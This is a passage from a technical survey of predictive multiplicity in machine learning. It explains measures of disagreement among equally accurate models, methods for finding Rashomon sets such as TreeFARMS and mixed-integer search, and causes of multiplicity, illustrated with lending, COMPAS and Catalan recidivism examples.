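Here wₘ is the probability of picking model m, pₘ is the list of probabilities it assigns to the classes, and p̄ is the average of those lists, weighted by w. H is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is. The formula takes the uncertainty before the model is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterward.

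Hsu and Calmon report 2^C. Its minimum is 1, when all the good models give identical probabilities. Its maximum is the number of classes, when, for each class, at least one good model predicts it with certainty. If the models give yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities, 2^C is 2 for each of the 12 contested applicants in the three-rule example and 1 for each of the other 88.

Capacity is often surprisingly low when it is calculated from probabilities. Scores of 9.3% and 40.0% for the same case give only 0.10 bits, or 1.07 on the reported scale. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 small neural networks on the COMPAS data, changing only the random seed, and kept those with a loss below 0.685 (the lowest was 0.68). For one 49-year-old with two prior offences, the scores ranged from 27% to 89%, which gives 0.31 bits, or 1.24. They warn that a value above 1.1 can already mean a substantial difference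 in scores, so a reader who expects important conflicts to have values near 2 would miss most of them.

A Rashomon set may contain infinitely many models, but the capacity for any one case never requires more models than there are classes. With two classes, the models with the lowest and highest scores are enough. Any model whose score lies between them can be replaced with a random choice between the two that has the same average score. This leaves the overall average p̄ unchanged, and with it the first term of the formula. Because entropy is concave, the two extreme predictions are on average no more uncertain than the one they replace, so the second term cannot rise and the information cannot fall.

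For the general case with c classes, Hsu and Calmon use Carathéodory's theorem, a result about mixtures of points. If p̄ is held fixed, the information is a linear function of the weights w. The weights must satisfy c equations: c − 1 to keep the average fixed, and one to make them add up to 1. A linear function of non-negative weights under c equations can always reach its maximum with at most c weights above zero.

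For yes-or-no outcomes, capacity therefore adds no information beyond the two ends of the viable prediction range. A lender can report the range instead, which applicants will find easier to understand. Capacity is more useful with many classes, where no single range describes the predictions.

### How often two good models agree

All the measures so far depend on extremes, so a single unusual model can determine the result. An applicant whom 77 of 78 good models would approve and one would refuse counts toward ambiguity as much as an applicant on whom they split 39 to 39. Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of models that give conflicting predictions, which is about 3% for the first applicant and 51% for the second. In the lender's three-rule example, the rules split two to one on each of the 12 contested applicants, so two of the three pairs disagree each time. Averaged over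 all 100 applicants, pairwise disagreement is 8%.

Self-consistency is the same idea stated as agreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, credit it to Cooper and colleagues (2024). In the original definition, a person's self-consistency is the probability that two models give her the same prediction when they are trained by the same procedure on equally large samples of the training data. Singh and Castillo extend the definition to any fixed collection of models, where self-consistency is one minus pairwise disagreement.

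The two versions can give very different results. A procedure that returned the same model from every sample would have perfect self-consistency across retraining, even if the Rashomon set contained thousands of conflicting models that the procedure never found. An unstable procedure, meanwhile, might return conflicting models that are too inaccurate to belong to the set. The retraining version measures how much a decision depends on the data sample and on chance during training, while the fixed-set version measures how much it depends on the choice among models that meet the same accuracy standard.

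Singh and Castillo used the fixed-set version to study RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They gathered records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, and counted people as recidivists if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. Their models were scoring systems that add up points for 43 features. They collected 78 of these models within a tolerance of one percentage point and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

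Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. They agreed this often even though the points they gave to the same feature varied widely. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about her. For a given total number of errors, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. From this, Singh and Castillo derive the lowest possible average self-consistency:

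1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is K times the models' average error rate and δ is the fractional part of μ. For two models with 7 errors each in 100 cases, this gives 86%, which is the lender's 14% limit again. The scoring systems from which the RisCanvi search began were wrong about some 35% of the test cases. For 78 models with that average error, the guarantee is only about 54%.

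Ambiguity was 44% on COMPAS, and about 30% of the people in the Catalan test set received conflicting predictions, but this gap doesn't show that the COMPAS results were unusually bad, because the two studies searched in different ways. Marx and colleagues looked for a conflicting model for each person in turn. Singh and Castillo collected models that were also nearly as fair as possible between groups, and whose scores could only fall when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation. They suggest that these requirements may have removed some of the disagreement. A search aimed at each person would probably find conflicting predictions for more than 30% of the people in the Catalan test set, though how many more is unknown.

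### Agreement and correctness

Models that agree can still be wrong. The lender's first two rules agree about 94 applicants but misjudge 4 of them. This matters if an organization uses disagreement to choose which cases a person reviews. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested such a system on language models. For each task, they fine-tuned many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and whether two sentences meant the same thing.

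Computing pairwise disagreement or a range of scores over 100 models takes a lot of compute. A consistency score is meant to estimate this disagreement from only a few models. It measures how far the models' average probability is from 50%, then subtracts the average amount by which their predictions change when the input changes slightly. A case scores high if the average prediction is far from the cutoff and stable. Scores from one, five or ten models tracked the disagreement among all 100 better than the alternatives tested, including an earlier score that used a single model's confidence. Most of the improvement came from going from one model to five.

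The system sends cases with low scores to a human reviewer. On the sentence-comparison task, about 40% of its wrong predictions went unreviewed with one model, about 25% with three, and about 15% with all 100. Any measure of disagreement would probably miss the remaining errors, because the models all make them with high confidence.

### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on who needs it. A refused applicant wants to know whether another good model would have approved her, while a lender about to replace its model wants to know how many decisions could change. The measures are also affected differently when an analyst finds more good models.

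| Question | Measure | If the analyst finds more good models |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could get a different decision from some good model? | Ambiguity | Can only stay the same or rise |
| How many decisions could change if one good model replaced the baseline? | Discrepancy | Can only stay the same or rise |
| How low or high could one person's risk score be? | Viable prediction range | Can only stay the same or widen |
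| How widely do predictions for one case vary across several classes? | Rashomon capacity | Can only stay the same or rise |
| How often do two good models picked at random conflict? | Pairwise disagreement | Can rise or fall |
| Would the same procedure give the same answer if run again on new data? | Self-consistency across retraining | Does not depend on them |

An incomplete search can therefore only understate the first four measures, as it did when 1,100 logistic regressions gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. But it can understate pairwise disagreement if it returns many near-copies of one model, or overstate it if it targets unusual models.

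## Finding the good models in practice

An incomplete search can miss much of the disagreement among good models. A program can avoid this for small decision trees by listing every good model, but analysts have to work from samples for neural networks.

### Listing every good decision tree

Even a class of small trees is too large to check one tree at a time. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes TreeFARMS, a program that can still list every good tree because it can prove that most of the class contains no good trees.

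TreeFARMS works with yes-or-no features. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf (an end point where the tree makes a prediction). Its tolerance is a percentage of the best score. If the lender sets the penalty at 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree has three leaves and makes 7 errors on the 100 applicants, the best score is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. With a tolerance of 10%, every tree that scores 0.11 or less counts as good.

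The program first finds the best score with an existing optimizer. It then grows trees from the top down, treating some leaves of each partial tree as finished while others may still split. For each partial tree, it works out the lowest score that any completed version could reach. If that score is above the threshold, the program discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

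Suppose a partial tree has three leaves, and the only finished one misjudges 6 applicants. If the rest of the tree turned out perfect, the score would be 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, which is low enough to keep exploring. But if the unfinished leaves contain three pairs of applicants with identical features and opposite outcomes, each pair adds at least one error, because no tree can tell its members apart. The lowest possible score is then 0.12, so the program drops the whole branch. The program also checks one split ahead. Every split adds a leaf, with its penalty of 0.01, so if the lowest possible score is already 0.105, no further split can produce a good tree.

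Each split creates two smaller problems, one for each side. Different sequences of splits often produce the same group of applicants, so the program solves each group once and reuses the answer. It also saves memory by grouping subtrees that have the same score. Xin and colleagues give an example with ten cases and a threshold of 0.40. The first split sends five cases to each side. The left side has five possible subtrees: one scores 0.30, two score 0.20 and two score 0.10. The right side has three: one scores 0.20 and two score 0.10. That makes 15 combinations, but the program adds only six pairs of scores. One pair, 0.30 and 0.20, exceeds the threshold. The other 14 trees are good, and the program stores them by their three total scores, with pointers to the subtrees instead of copies.

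The running time depends heavily on the data. These results are for a tolerance of 10% (15% for the congressional votes):

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Time | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | about 265,000 |
| Monk2 (a small benchmark) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | about 106 million |
| FICO credit histories | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | about 81,000 |
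| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

Xin and colleagues ran ordinary methods that build many varied trees for the same amount of time as TreeFARMS. On COMPAS, random forests found only about 200 of the 265,000 good trees. The gap was smaller on FICO, where random forests produced good trees at about 15% of TreeFARMS's rate.

A long list of good models may contain little variety. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) examined the output of TreeFARMS on four data sets and found many trees with identical decision logic. Two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make the same prediction for every input.

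The list is also complete only for the yes-or-no features that the analyst supplies. If the analyst turns age into features such as "under 21" and "under 23" but not "under 30", TreeFARMS cannot find a good tree that splits at 30. *ArborEnum* (2026) removes this restriction by working with continuous features directly.

Memory is another limit. With a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, COMPAS has about 10¹² good trees. TreeFARMS can count them and sample uniformly from them, but it cannot list them all. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order, starting with the best, so the analyst can stop at any point. It is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and uses as little as a tenth of the memory. Exact listing is still impractical for deep trees and large data sets, so *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) computes an approximate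 set.

### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a chain of "if ... then ... else if" rules that ends in a default prediction. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) adapts an optimizer that finds a single rule list so that it returns all the good ones. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 15 percentage points, it found all 23,354 good lists of up to three rules in about 1,000 seconds. An earlier method, which reran the optimizer for each new list, found 40 before reaching its 6,000-second limit.

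With a tolerance of one point, ambiguity among the rule lists was 29% and discrepancy was 11%. Looser tolerances admit much sharper conflicts. Mata and colleagues show two lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9% that disagree about 32.5% of the people. One predicts reoffending for people with more than three prior offences and no juvenile misdemeanours. The other predicts it for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences at all. (Each list also has another rule that predicts reoffending.)

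Generalized additive models add up a separate contribution from each feature. According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), researchers have approximated the set of good models in this class with high-dimensional ellipsoids. For least squares, the ellipsoid is exact.

### Searching for the most different model

An analyst can find the discrepancy without listing the good models. Marx and colleagues did this for linear classifiers using mixed-integer programming, a method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and others can be any number.

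One way to set up the problem is to give each applicant i a variable dᵢ, which is 1 if the new classifier contradicts the baseline about that applicant and 0 if it agrees. The aim is to make the sum of the dᵢ as large as possible. Contradicting the baseline adds an error where the baseline was right and removes one where it was wrong. The new classifier is therefore within the tolerance if

(sum of dᵢ where the baseline is right) − (sum of dᵢ where it is wrong) ≤ nε

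The solver must also avoid patterns of contradictions that no linear classifier could produce. Write the baseline's prediction as bᵢ = +1 or −1, and let the new classifier approve applicant i when its score w·xᵢ is positive. Two inequalities connect each dᵢ to the coefficients w:

bᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≤ −γ + M(1 − dᵢ)

bᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ − M dᵢ

Here γ is a small positive number and M is a very large one. If dᵢ = 1, the first inequality forces the new score to have the opposite sign from the baseline's prediction, and M is large enough that the second inequality always holds. If dᵢ = 0, the second inequality forces the signs to match, and the first always holds.

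The solver first lets each dᵢ be a fraction, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the true answer. It then fixes the variables at 0 or 1, a few at a time, and abandons any branch whose upper bound is no better than the value of the best classifier found so far. TreeFARMS discards partial trees for much the same reason.

Measuring ambiguity takes more computation, because it requires a separate search for each person. In each search, the analyst sets that person's dᵢ to 1 and minimizes the error.

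### Sampling neural networks

The simplest way to look for other good neural networks is to train again with a new random seed and keep the result if its loss is within the tolerance. Each new model requires a full training run. This method doesn't train the models to disagree, so many of them may add little variation. Hsu and Calmon trained 163 networks on COMPAS and picked 10, which showed most of the variation in scores.

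Hsu and Calmon also searched for disagreement directly, with a method called adversarial weight perturbation. They start with a trained network and choose one person and one class. They adjust the weights step by step to raise the network's score for that class, and stop when the loss reaches the tolerance. They repeat this for every class. On four data sets, the method found higher Rashomon capacity than retraining 100 networks with new seeds did.

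For two classes and 10,000 people, the method requires 20,000 such searches. Hsu and Calmon say it is still too slow for data sets with millions of cases. It can also miss good models, because each search follows a single path from the network the analyst already has. As with ambiguity, a network altered to change one person's score may not be one anybody would have chosen to use.

Dropout is usually part of training, but *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* applies it to a network that has already been trained. Each random choice of what to remove from the network gives a different model, and the analyst keeps those with a low enough loss. The method ran 20 to 5,000 times faster than alternatives such as retraining and gave better estimates of multiplicity.

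The dropout rate controls how far the loss is likely to rise. For a linear model that drops each coefficient with probability p, the expected rise in the summed squared error is

p(1 − p) Σⱼ wⱼ² sⱼ

where wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and sⱼ is the sum of that feature's squared values over all the cases. (The comparison is with a model whose coefficients are all multiplied by 1 − p.) Dropping half the coefficients raises the error about 25 times as much as dropping 1% of them. A low rate therefore keeps more models within the tolerance, but it also keeps them close to the original. Dropout may miss good networks that solve the problem in a very different way.

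### How much a sample misses

If every model in a sample belongs to the Rashomon set, leaving out other good models can only understate ambiguity, discrepancy and capacity. If an analyst uses dropout without checking the loss, inaccurate models will inflate the result. A search that misses the best model can also inflate it, because the analyst measures the tolerance from a worse model and may admit models that are not good enough.

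Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, provide evidence that the shortfall can be small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models conflict about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction for her. They propose reporting a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of good models on the losing side of the vote. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. (The Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a regulator might accept accuracy figures for groups instead.)

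To limit the computation, they train a modest number of models while varying both the settings and the training data. An experiment with artificial data shows why varying the training data matters. Half of the points lay in a region where the two labels were evenly mixed, so good models should have split evenly over them. The researchers first trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the settings and the random seed, and the trees behaved much alike even in the mixed region. When they trained just 200 trees, each on its own random draw of 800 points, they found far more of the expected disagreement.

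They then compared their method with TreeFARMS, using a tolerance of five percentage points. On COMPAS, their 500 varied trees had an ambiguity of 48.0%, while the more than two million good trees TreeFARMS found had an ambiguity of 52.0%. The sample therefore captured 92% of the ambiguity with about 0.025% as many trees. The researchers measured the tolerance from the best tree TreeFARMS found, so the sample did not benefit from a looser threshold.

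Marx and colleagues had much less success with 1,100 logistic regressions fitted to COMPAS, which showed an ambiguity of 10% when the full figure was 44%. Those models were all trained on the same data and differed only in their penalties, and the tolerance was one point instead of five. Together, the two results suggest that varying the training data matters more than training many models.

The COMPAS comparison may make small samples look more reliable than they are, though. Its 12 yes-or-no features cover sex, age band, juvenile record and number of prior offences, and allow at most 320 different profiles. Every tree must treat people with the same profile alike, which limits how much 500 trees can disagree. Neural networks with detailed inputs can differ in many more ways, and there is no complete list of the good ones to check a sample against.

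Even on COMPAS, about 4% of people had a conflicting prediction from some good tree that the sample missed. A sample's conflict ratios can also be too high, because a sample reflects the trees that training tends to produce, while TreeFARMS counts every good tree equally. The sample overstated the number of people with substantial conflict on COMPAS and on student dropout data, but tended to understate it on a European social survey.

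### Predictions that change after an update

Organizations often retrain their models when new data arrive. Predictive churn is the share of cases whose prediction changes as a result. If a model with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%, churn can range from 1%, when the new model only corrects old mistakes, to 19%, when the two models make no mistakes in common.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, asked whether disagreement among the good models can show in advance whose predictions will change. They used three data sets on income, credit and mortgages. For each one, they collected good networks by repeating the training with different random choices, and noted the test cases on which these networks disagreed. They then simulated a large update, from half of the training data to all of it, and a small one, from 95% to all of it.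 The results for standard networks were:

| Data set | Ambiguous cases | Changed by large update | Share of those changes that were ambiguous | Changed by small update | Share of those changes that were ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

If the small update to the credit model had changed predictions at random, only about 5% of the changes would have been among the ambiguous cases. The actual share was 85%, so the sample gave a useful warning. It was less reliable for the large update, where more than half of the changes affected people about whom the sampled networks had all agreed. (The 68% for HMDA is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. If 2.1% of the cases were ambiguous and 4.2% changed, at most half of the changes could have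 been ambiguous.)

For decision trees, a theorem by Xin and colleagues helps explain why the effects of small updates are easier to anticipate. If a lender deletes k of its n records, the best tree for the remaining records scores at most 2k/n worse on the full data than the original best tree. Deleting one record in 100 makes this gap at most 0.02. If the Rashomon set's tolerance is at least that large, the set already contained the new tree, so anyone whose prediction changes already had an ambiguous prediction. If the lender deletes half of its records, the bound is 1, which is too large to be useful.

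Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tested networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. More cases were ambiguous with these networks, between 10% and 14%, and those cases included 81% to 91% of the changes from small updates. Part of that improvement comes from flagging more people. A search thorough enough to find nearly everyone ambiguous would catch nearly every change, but it would not help the lender decide whom to watch.

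The lender also can't expect to reduce churn by swapping its network for one trained with a different random seed. Neither seed has an advantage before training, so the expected number of changes at the next model update is the same for both.

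## What makes the set of good models larger

When many models fit equally well, collecting more data sometimes rules out some of them and sometimes makes no difference. Parikh uses this distinction to sort the causes of large Rashomon sets into three kinds. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, and their effects fade with more cases of the same kind. Structural causes, such as a variable that nobody recorded, persist however many cases there are. Procedural causes are the modeller's choices, such as stopping training early or allowing only certain kinds of model.

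### Small samples

The lender's 100 past applicants are too few to separate a rule with a 7% error rate from one with 9%. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error would fall from 2.6 percentage points to 0.26, and the lender could usually tell the two rules apart. For a whole class of models, the gap between training error and true error is at most of order √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of cases, n, halves this limit. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class is.

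Whether the Rashomon set also shrinks depends on how the lender sets the tolerance ε. If the lender ties ε to the uncertainty in its error rates, more data lets it lower ε and drop some models. If it keeps ε at 0.01, more data only brings the set closer to the true Rashomon set for that tolerance, which may be large. In least squares with two standardized features, a fixed tolerance on the average error gives the same area of good models for a million cases as for a thousand. Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data therefore holds only if the tolerance also shrinks.

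### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

Noise in the outcomes can also enlarge the set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin) describes one way this happens. Noisier outcomes make a model's loss more variable, which widens the gap between training error and true error. Analysts who notice the gap switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are good.

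Noise here means anything that makes the recorded outcome hard to predict, such as a clerical error or a reliable borrower losing her job. The paper cites estimates of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real data sets.

The first link is a short calculation. Suppose each recorded outcome flips with probability ρ (rho), which is less than one half. A model with error rate L is now wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right and the outcome flipped. Its new error rate is

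L_ρ = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ

The loss on a single case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is L_ρ(1 − L_ρ). This variance rises with ρ for any model that does better than guessing. The paper proves similar results for noise that affects some groups more than others, and for two bell-shaped classes that move closer together.

Here is the calculation for two of the lender's possible rules:

| Outcomes flipped | Error of rule A | Error of rule B | Difference | Variance of A's loss |
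|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points | 0.065 |
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 1.6 points | 0.132 |
| 25% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 1.0 point | 0.204 |

Noise also multiplies the difference between any two error rates by 1 − 2ρ, which brings the two rules closer together. If rule A is the best in the class and the tolerance is one percentage point, rule B is outside the Rashomon set when the outcomes are clean and inside it when a quarter of them flip. This effect does not depend on the rest of the chain, and a larger sample would not remove it because it appears in the expected error rates. At a fixed tolerance, noise is therefore a more lasting cause of a larger set than Parikh's "statistical" label suggests.

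For the second link, the paper uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Take a finite class, and let |R| be the number of models in its true Rashomon set and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in that set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(|R|/δ))

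With 1,000 cases, 100,000 good models and δ = 0.01, raising σ² from 0.065 to 0.132 raises this limit from 5.7 to 7.6 percentage points. A higher limit does not prove that the gap itself is larger, but the researchers also measured the gap in experiments. On four data sets, they fixed the depth of a decision tree and flipped up to 25% of the outcomes. The gap between training and validation accuracy grew with the noise.

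No theorem supports the third link, because it concerns what people do. The researchers instead simulated an analyst who picks the depth of a tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to test each option. As they added noise, the chosen depth fell, and so did the chosen number of trees in a boosted model. These simulations show what a careful analyst would do, but the researchers also complain that practitioners often use complicated black-box models on noisy data. The third link fails for those practitioners, so the later steps in the chain do not follow.

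The fourth link is that deeper trees bring in more good models but many more bad ones, so the good share falls. The paper proves this for fully grown trees on yes-or-no features under two main assumptions. First, there must be enough useless features that no tree built only from them is good. Second, in every leaf of every good tree, the correctly classified cases must outnumber the misclassified ones by at least a fraction ε of the whole data set. The paper calls both assumptions typical in practice, but the second is demanding. With a tolerance ε of five percentage points, every leaf must hold at least 5% of the cases, which is impossible for a fully grown tree of depth five because it has 32 leaves.

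For deeper trees the evidence is experimental. The researchers computed Rashomon ratios for trees of depth one to seven on 14 data sets, and pattern ratios for linear models with one to four non-zero coefficients on six. The ratios fell as the models became more complex. (In the 2019 experiments of Semenova and colleagues, the fall often began only once extra depth had stopped reducing the error much.)

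### When a larger share does not mean more disagreement

An analyst who follows this path ends up with a larger Rashomon ratio, but the good models may disagree less than before. Suppose she limits her trees to depth three instead of seven. Every tree she still allows was also in the larger class. If the lowest error is the same in both classes, her new Rashomon set is a subset of the old one, so ambiguity cannot increase.

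In ridge regression, the ratio of good models to all allowed models can rise while the set of good models gets smaller. Adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect as a stronger penalty on large coefficients, and the paper proves that this raises the ratio. With a single feature whose average square is 1, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 shortens the range of good coefficients by about 26% and the range of all allowed coefficients by 68%, so the ratio becomes 2.3 times as large.

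Rudin and colleagues treat the good models in a simple class as representatives of the original, larger class, so they take a large ratio of good models in the simple class as a sign that the larger class contains many good models. This is plausible as a claim about how many good models there are, but it doesn't imply that those models conflict. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, the larger groups of good networks often disagreed less.

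The paper does offer a more direct argument that noise increases disagreement. It defines pattern diversity as the average share of cases on which two of the good patterns of predictions differ. This is close to pairwise disagreement, except that many models with the same predictions count only once. If the lowest error rate is L, then

pattern diversity ≤ 2(L + ε)(1 − L − ε) + 2ε

For the lender, with L = 0.07 and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is about 17%. If a tenth of the outcomes flip, the best rule's expected error rate becomes 15.6% and the upper limit rises to about 30%. Again, only the upper limit is sure to rise, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no lower limit.

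Their experiments mostly support the argument. On 12 data sets, they added up to 25% noise and used TreeFARMS to list all the good trees of depth up to four. The numbers of good trees and good patterns rose on average, and both ratios rose with them because the class stayed the same. Pattern diversity rose on most data sets but stayed about the same on two, including the FICO credit histories. The researchers suspect those two were already very noisy.

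### Causes that more data cannot remove

Correlated features can be either a statistical or a structural cause. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, the good models lie along a long, thin ellipse, but enough data and a tight tolerance will still show which feature matters. If the lender records both monthly and annual income, and annual income is always exactly 12 times monthly income, no amount of data can determine the two coefficients separately. The equally good models all make the same predictions while that relation holds, but they can disagree when it breaks, for example on a seasonal worker who earned nothing last month.

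A model with more parameters than cases also has many best solutions. If the lender fits 30 coefficients to 20 applicants, the solutions with the lowest squared error form a family with at least 10 dimensions. They all give the same predictions for the 20 applicants and can differ about almost anyone else. For a fixed linear model, this is curable. Once there are at least 30 applicants whose features are not redundant, only one best solution remains. The problem persists if the analyst keeps enlarging the model as the data grow, as often happens with neural networks. (The next section covers one such case, a regression on random features.)

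Neural networks also have loss functions with many separate minima, and Parikh counts this as a structural cause because more data need not reduce them to one. Many of these minima are the same network with its units reordered, but others differ in substance. Parikh describes image classifiers that researchers trained to be accurate while relying on different concepts. They could recognize a tiger by its orange stripes, its hunting or the jungle around it. The networks were similar in their early layers and diverged in the later ones. However, the training method was designed to push them apart, and Parikh notes that changing only the random seed often leaves a network's reasoning much the same.

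The clearest structural cause is a variable or outcome that the data never include. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its applicants, and 90% of those it approves repay. What share of all applicants would repay if everyone got a loan? The approved applicants who repay make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the total. The other 40% of applicants never got a loan. If q is the share of them who would have repaid, the answer is

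0.54 + 0.40q

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 54% and 94%. Every value in that range fits the lender's records exactly. Ten million more applications handled in the same way would make the figure for approved applicants more precise but would add no information about the others.

Econometricians call this partial identification. Even if they knew the whole distribution of the observable data, they could narrow the answer only to a set of values, called the identification region. Charles Manski derived an interval of this kind for the effect of a treatment when unrecorded factors influence both who gets it and how they fare. Parikh argues that partial identification is the special case of the Rashomon effect in which ε = 0 and the multiplicity remains in an infinite sample. The second condition excludes the earlier example with five applicants. Ten cutoffs made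 no errors there, so a zero tolerance left ten rules, but a few more applicants with incomes between $30,000 and $40,000 could have separated them.

The lender can narrow its range in two ways. It can assume that the people it refused would have repaid no more often than those it approved, which lowers the upper end to 90%, but it cannot test that assumption with its records. Or it can collect a different kind of data by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

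Records can also leave the direction of cause and effect open. Suppose people who take a budgeting course repay more often, but among people with equal savings, those who took the course repay no more often than those who didn't. The course might raise savings, which help people repay. Or people with more savings might be more likely both to take the course and to repay. Both explanations can fit the records perfectly, but offering the course to more people would increase repayment only if the first is true.

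### Preparing the data

Procedural causes begin before training, when the analyst decides how to clean and adjust the data. One common problem is class imbalance, in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. Analysts often correct it by repeating rare cases, deleting common ones or creating artificial cases. SMOTE, a popular method for creating artificial cases, places each one between two real cases of the rarer class.

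*Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) tested ten balancing methods on 21 data sets in which the common outcome was 1.5 to 130 times as frequent as the rare one. All ten methods increased disagreement among the good models. One variant of SMOTE raised the average discrepancy from 0.4 to 0.6, and the average share of good models that contradicted the baseline about a given case from 0.1 to 0.2. The sets of good models came from short automated searches, so the figures may depend heavily on which models the tool happened to train.

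On unbalanced data, a model can do well by almost always predicting the common outcome, and models that do this will agree with one another. Balancing the data removes that easy solution, which may explain part of the increase. Marx and colleagues also balanced their rearrest data, so balancing may account for some of the ambiguity they found.

Balancing also raised the AUC. SMOTE raised it by about 0.1, with a discrepancy of around 0.5. Near Miss, which deletes common cases, raised it by only 0.02, with a discrepancy of 0.7, so a bank that used it would have gained very little accuracy and had a good deal of disagreement between models.

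Cavus and Biecek also tried filtering, which drops features with no statistically significant relation to the outcome. They conclude that it was "instrumental in reducing predictive multiplicity", and for one balancing method it lowered the discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.3. Their significance tests don't support such a general conclusion. Neither the discrepancy (p = 0.88) nor the average share of contradicting models (p = 0.78) differed significantly across the filtering options. When they took the balancing method into account, only the average share differed significantly, and they report that filtering had increased it.

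### Small changes to the data

Many steps in data preparation change only a few records. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that such small changes cannot alter the Rashomon set very much. If two data sets of n cases differ in K of them, any model's error rate differs between the two by at most K/n, and so does the lowest error rate. Every good model for one data set is then good for the other if the analyst raises the tolerance by 2K/n. In tests on four data sets, more than 80% of the models remained in the set after the researchers altered 6% of the cases. However, for a change of that size, the guarantee requires raising the tolerance by 12 percentage points, several times the usual 1–3%.

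The same paper proves that the set is stable when the mix of cases shifts slightly while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For a tolerance of 0.02, the share of applicants of any given type can change by at most half a percentage point. The shift in applicants at the lender's new branch would far exceed that limit.

*Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) compares versions of a data set that differ in a few cases, and shows that the version with more overlap between its two classes has the smaller Rashomon set. This seems to contradict the noise argument, because more overlap makes the task harder, and by that argument a harder task should have more good models.

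The explanation is that the paper applies one fixed error limit to both versions of the data, on the view that the standard for a good model should not change with the way a developer cleans the data. Suppose the lender accepts any rule with at most 8 errors, then replaces one applicant whom all the good rules judged correctly with one whom they all misjudge. A rule that made 8 errors now makes 9 and drops out. If the lender had set the limit relative to the best rule's error, the limit would also have risen by one, and the set of good rules would have stayed the same.

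Their proof covers data sets that differ in a single case, and assumes that one version of that case is harder to predict for all the good models. For larger differences, they offer a conjecture and experiments. In one set of tests, they started with a small labelled sample of income data and compared ways of choosing further cases to label. More overlap usually went with lower ambiguity. The rank correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression but from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests.

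They also used the result to develop methods for raising or lowering ambiguity on purpose. To lower it, a developer labels the cases about which current models are least confident. Adding these cases makes it harder for a model to stay under the fixed limit, even though they are also the cases most likely to cause conflict. The developer can do much the same with missing values by filling in the plausible value that makes the model least confident. On the income data, ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how missing values were filled in. An applicant's chance of facing a conflict can therefore depend on a step the developer may regard as routine data cleaning.

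### Privacy

A developer can also deliberately add random noise, during or after training, to protect the people in the training data. The goal is differential privacy, which means that changing any one person's record changes the probability of producing any particular group of models by only a limited factor. The developer has to add more noise to get stronger privacy.

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, work out the effect exactly for one method, in which the lender fits a logistic regression and then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coefficient. Let w be the original coefficients and x an applicant's features. The probability that the noisy model approves her is

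p = Φ(w·x / (|x|σ))

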